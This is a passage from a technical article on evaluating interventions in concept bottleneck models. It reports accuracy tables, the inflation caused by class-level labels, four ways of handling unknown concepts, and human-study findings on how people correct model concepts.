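| Expert, up to one | 88.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| Expert, up to three | 86.6 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 81.4 |
| Expert, all | 86.0 | 84.6 | 84.3 | 85.4 |
| Language model, up to one | 83.9 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
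| Language model, up to three | 83.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Language model, all | 83.6 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 84.7 |

With perfect corrections, the energy-based model's accuracy rises from 87.3% at the start to 91.0% at the end, but it is below its starting level after one to three concepts are corrected. Before any correction, this version predicts the type directly from the image. After the first correction, it uses its concept predictions instead, most of which nobody has checked.

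A similar dip occurs on Derm7pt, a real medical dataset of skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians. The label-free model started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% with up to two concepts corrected, and ended at 68.8% with all of them corrected.

The order of corrections also changes the curve. On CUB, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they corrected concepts in random order, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain concepts. So two intervention values are comparable only if the tests correct the same concepts in the same order. It is also worth testing random orders, because some orders can be harmful even when the usual one is not.

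Accuracy after full correction can be low even when the chosen values are right. In another robot test, the concept list included only the six foot shapes seen in training, although the test robots had ten. Even after every concept was corrected for the selected robots, the standard model reached only 85.7% accuracy, below the 88% of an ordinary network without concepts. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that noisy training labels also reduced accuracy after full correction on both CUB and AwA2.

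Accuracy before corrections is also a poor predictor of how well a model will respond to them. When the robot researchers forced the weight on "has knees" to zero, the standard model became more accurate without corrections because it no longer relied on guesses about knees. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, instead of about eight.

### How class-level labels flatter the curve

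Intervention curves based on class-level labels overstate what a person could achieve, because each correction enters the value typical of the species. When Shin and colleagues used each image's own labels instead of the majority vote for its class, corrections on CUB raised the error. They had given the task predictor an extra layer and retuned its training, so an overly simple predictor is unlikely to explain the result.

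The workers' labels may contain less information about the species than the model's predictions do. In the tests by Saralajew and colleagues, the labels alone were enough to identify 37.5% of the birds, while the joint model trained on them identified 58.2%. Replacing all of that model's predictions with the workers' labels would probably make it less accurate, whatever numbers represent "present" and "absent".

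Shin and colleagues also used artificial data to test how varying the concept labels within a class affects error. They reversed each concept value with a set probability, so examples of the same class no longer had identical concepts. More reversals raised the error both before any concepts were corrected and after all of them were.

Corrections can improve accuracy even with per-image labels. *Measuring What Matters* used the workers' labels for the first 25 CUB species, with all 312 attributes as concepts. Accuracy was 39.6% without corrections, 43.6% with up to one, 42.5% with up to ten, and 70.6% with all. Most of the gain therefore required far more answers than a person would give. These results come from a single training run, with far fewer species than usual and nearly three times the usual number of concepts.

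To measure how much species labels inflate the results, a developer can plot two curves for the same trained model, one using species labels and one using the labels for each photograph. A third curve could use only the labels that workers marked "definitely", which cover about 55% of image-concept pairs, and leave the model's other concept predictions unchanged. If the choice between two intervention values depends on the curve, the per-image curves are the better guide because they are closer to what a person would experience.

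### Step 3: marking concepts as unknown

The next test compares four ways to handle "cannot tell": entering zero, entering the training mean, keeping the model's prediction, and marginalizing. The test should apply each one to the same images, after the same other corrections. It should mark all concepts for a body part as unknown together.

The simplest version of the test randomly chooses which body parts the simulated person cannot see. It detects values that act as evidence, such as a zero that lowers the probability of every black-winged species. But it favours keeping the model's prediction, because a wing hidden from the simulated person is still in the concept predictor's input image. Marginalizing has the same advantage if its weights come from that prediction.

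The second version uses parts that CUB's visibility records mark as hidden. The test scores only the species, so it doesn't require knowing the colour of a hidden wing. If keeping the prediction was clearly best for random parts but not for hidden ones, the model was relying on seeing the part. Photographs with hidden parts may also be harder in other ways, so comparing treatments within each set is safer than comparing accuracy between the sets.

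Covering a visible part allows the same photograph to be tested with the part visible and hidden, but the cover itself can change the model's prediction. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part, a concept embedding model changed its species prediction in 19.4% of cases, although its concept scores barely changed. The test therefore needs to record the model's prediction after the blur but before any value is entered. Otherwise, errors caused by the blur will be attributed to the entered value.

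A simple way to check calibration is to take each photograph with a hidden wing and add up the probabilities that the model gives to species with black wings. The average of these totals should equal the share of these photographs that actually show such species. Entering "not black" for a hidden wing will make the average too low, and entering too high a value will make it too high.

The treatments may differ by less than the noise in the test. At an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error on CUB's 5,794 test photographs is about half a percentage point, and larger for the subset with hidden parts. Counting the photographs classified correctly under only one of two treatments gives a more sensitive comparison than two separate accuracy figures.

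The robot benchmark could provide a cleaner test. Some of its written descriptions mention a body part without its shape, such as "it has feet", and others omit the part entirely. The benchmark still records the true shape, so a researcher could check both the final answer and the weights used for marginalizing. A researcher could also use the benchmark's settings for missing labels to test whether a treatment's performance depends on why the labels are missing.

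### Step 4: people who make mistakes

The final test repeats the others with imperfect answers. In the robot results, the standard model benefited less as the expert replaced more of its concept predictions, because the expert also replaced correct predictions with wrong values.

Which concepts someone gets wrong matters as much as how many. The language model matched the simulated expert's overall accuracy, but it was right about knees only 50% of the time. Swapping only their answers about knees raised the language model's result with up to one correction from 83.9% to 88.5%, and lowered the expert's from 88.6% to 84.0%. A test that simulates a person with the same error rate for every concept would not reveal this problem.

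Bogani and colleagues measured what real people do with a model's concepts. They analysed data from 705 participants, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. The first four rows of the table show the participants' own final accuracy.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
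|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with the answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

Showing participants editable concepts did not significantly improve accuracy over showing them only the model's answer in either task. On sparrows, participants who changed at least one concept during the session reached 86%, significantly better than the 79% with the answer alone. These participants may have been more motivated to begin with, although the same comparison showed no benefit on emails.

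A perfect simulated corrector changes every wrong concept it is asked about and no right ones. These participants left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. They also changed some right ones, which matters more as a model improves. If a model got 50 of 1,000 concepts wrong and people behaved as they did with the sparrows, they would change about 17 of the wrong values and 48 of the right ones. Their changes would improve the concepts on balance only if the model got more than about 13% of them wrong. These estimates are rough because some participants may have changed a concept only to see what happened and then changed it back.

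*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies in which such experimenting was common. Twelve people with dermatology expertise diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 other participants played Blackjack. Some groups had sliders for changing the concepts. The researchers counted a change as an error correction if the person moved a slider only once and left it within 0.1 of either end. Of the experts' 93 changes, 48 qualified, as did 83 of the Blackjack players' 243. The rest included middle values and repeated adjustments, which a test that enters only 0 and 1 does not cover.

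The changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. The answers improved for a deliberately weakened Blackjack model and tended to get worse for the accurate Blackjack model and the skin model. The samples were small, and Bogani and colleagues point out that sliders are a confusing way to record a yes-or-no fact.

A more realistic simulated person would therefore leave many errors uncorrected, change a few correct entries to wrong ones and sometimes make no changes. Testing "cannot tell" replies still requires real participants, because Bogani and colleagues chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. A study with a separate "cannot tell" button could record how often people use it and compare the four treatments on those replies.
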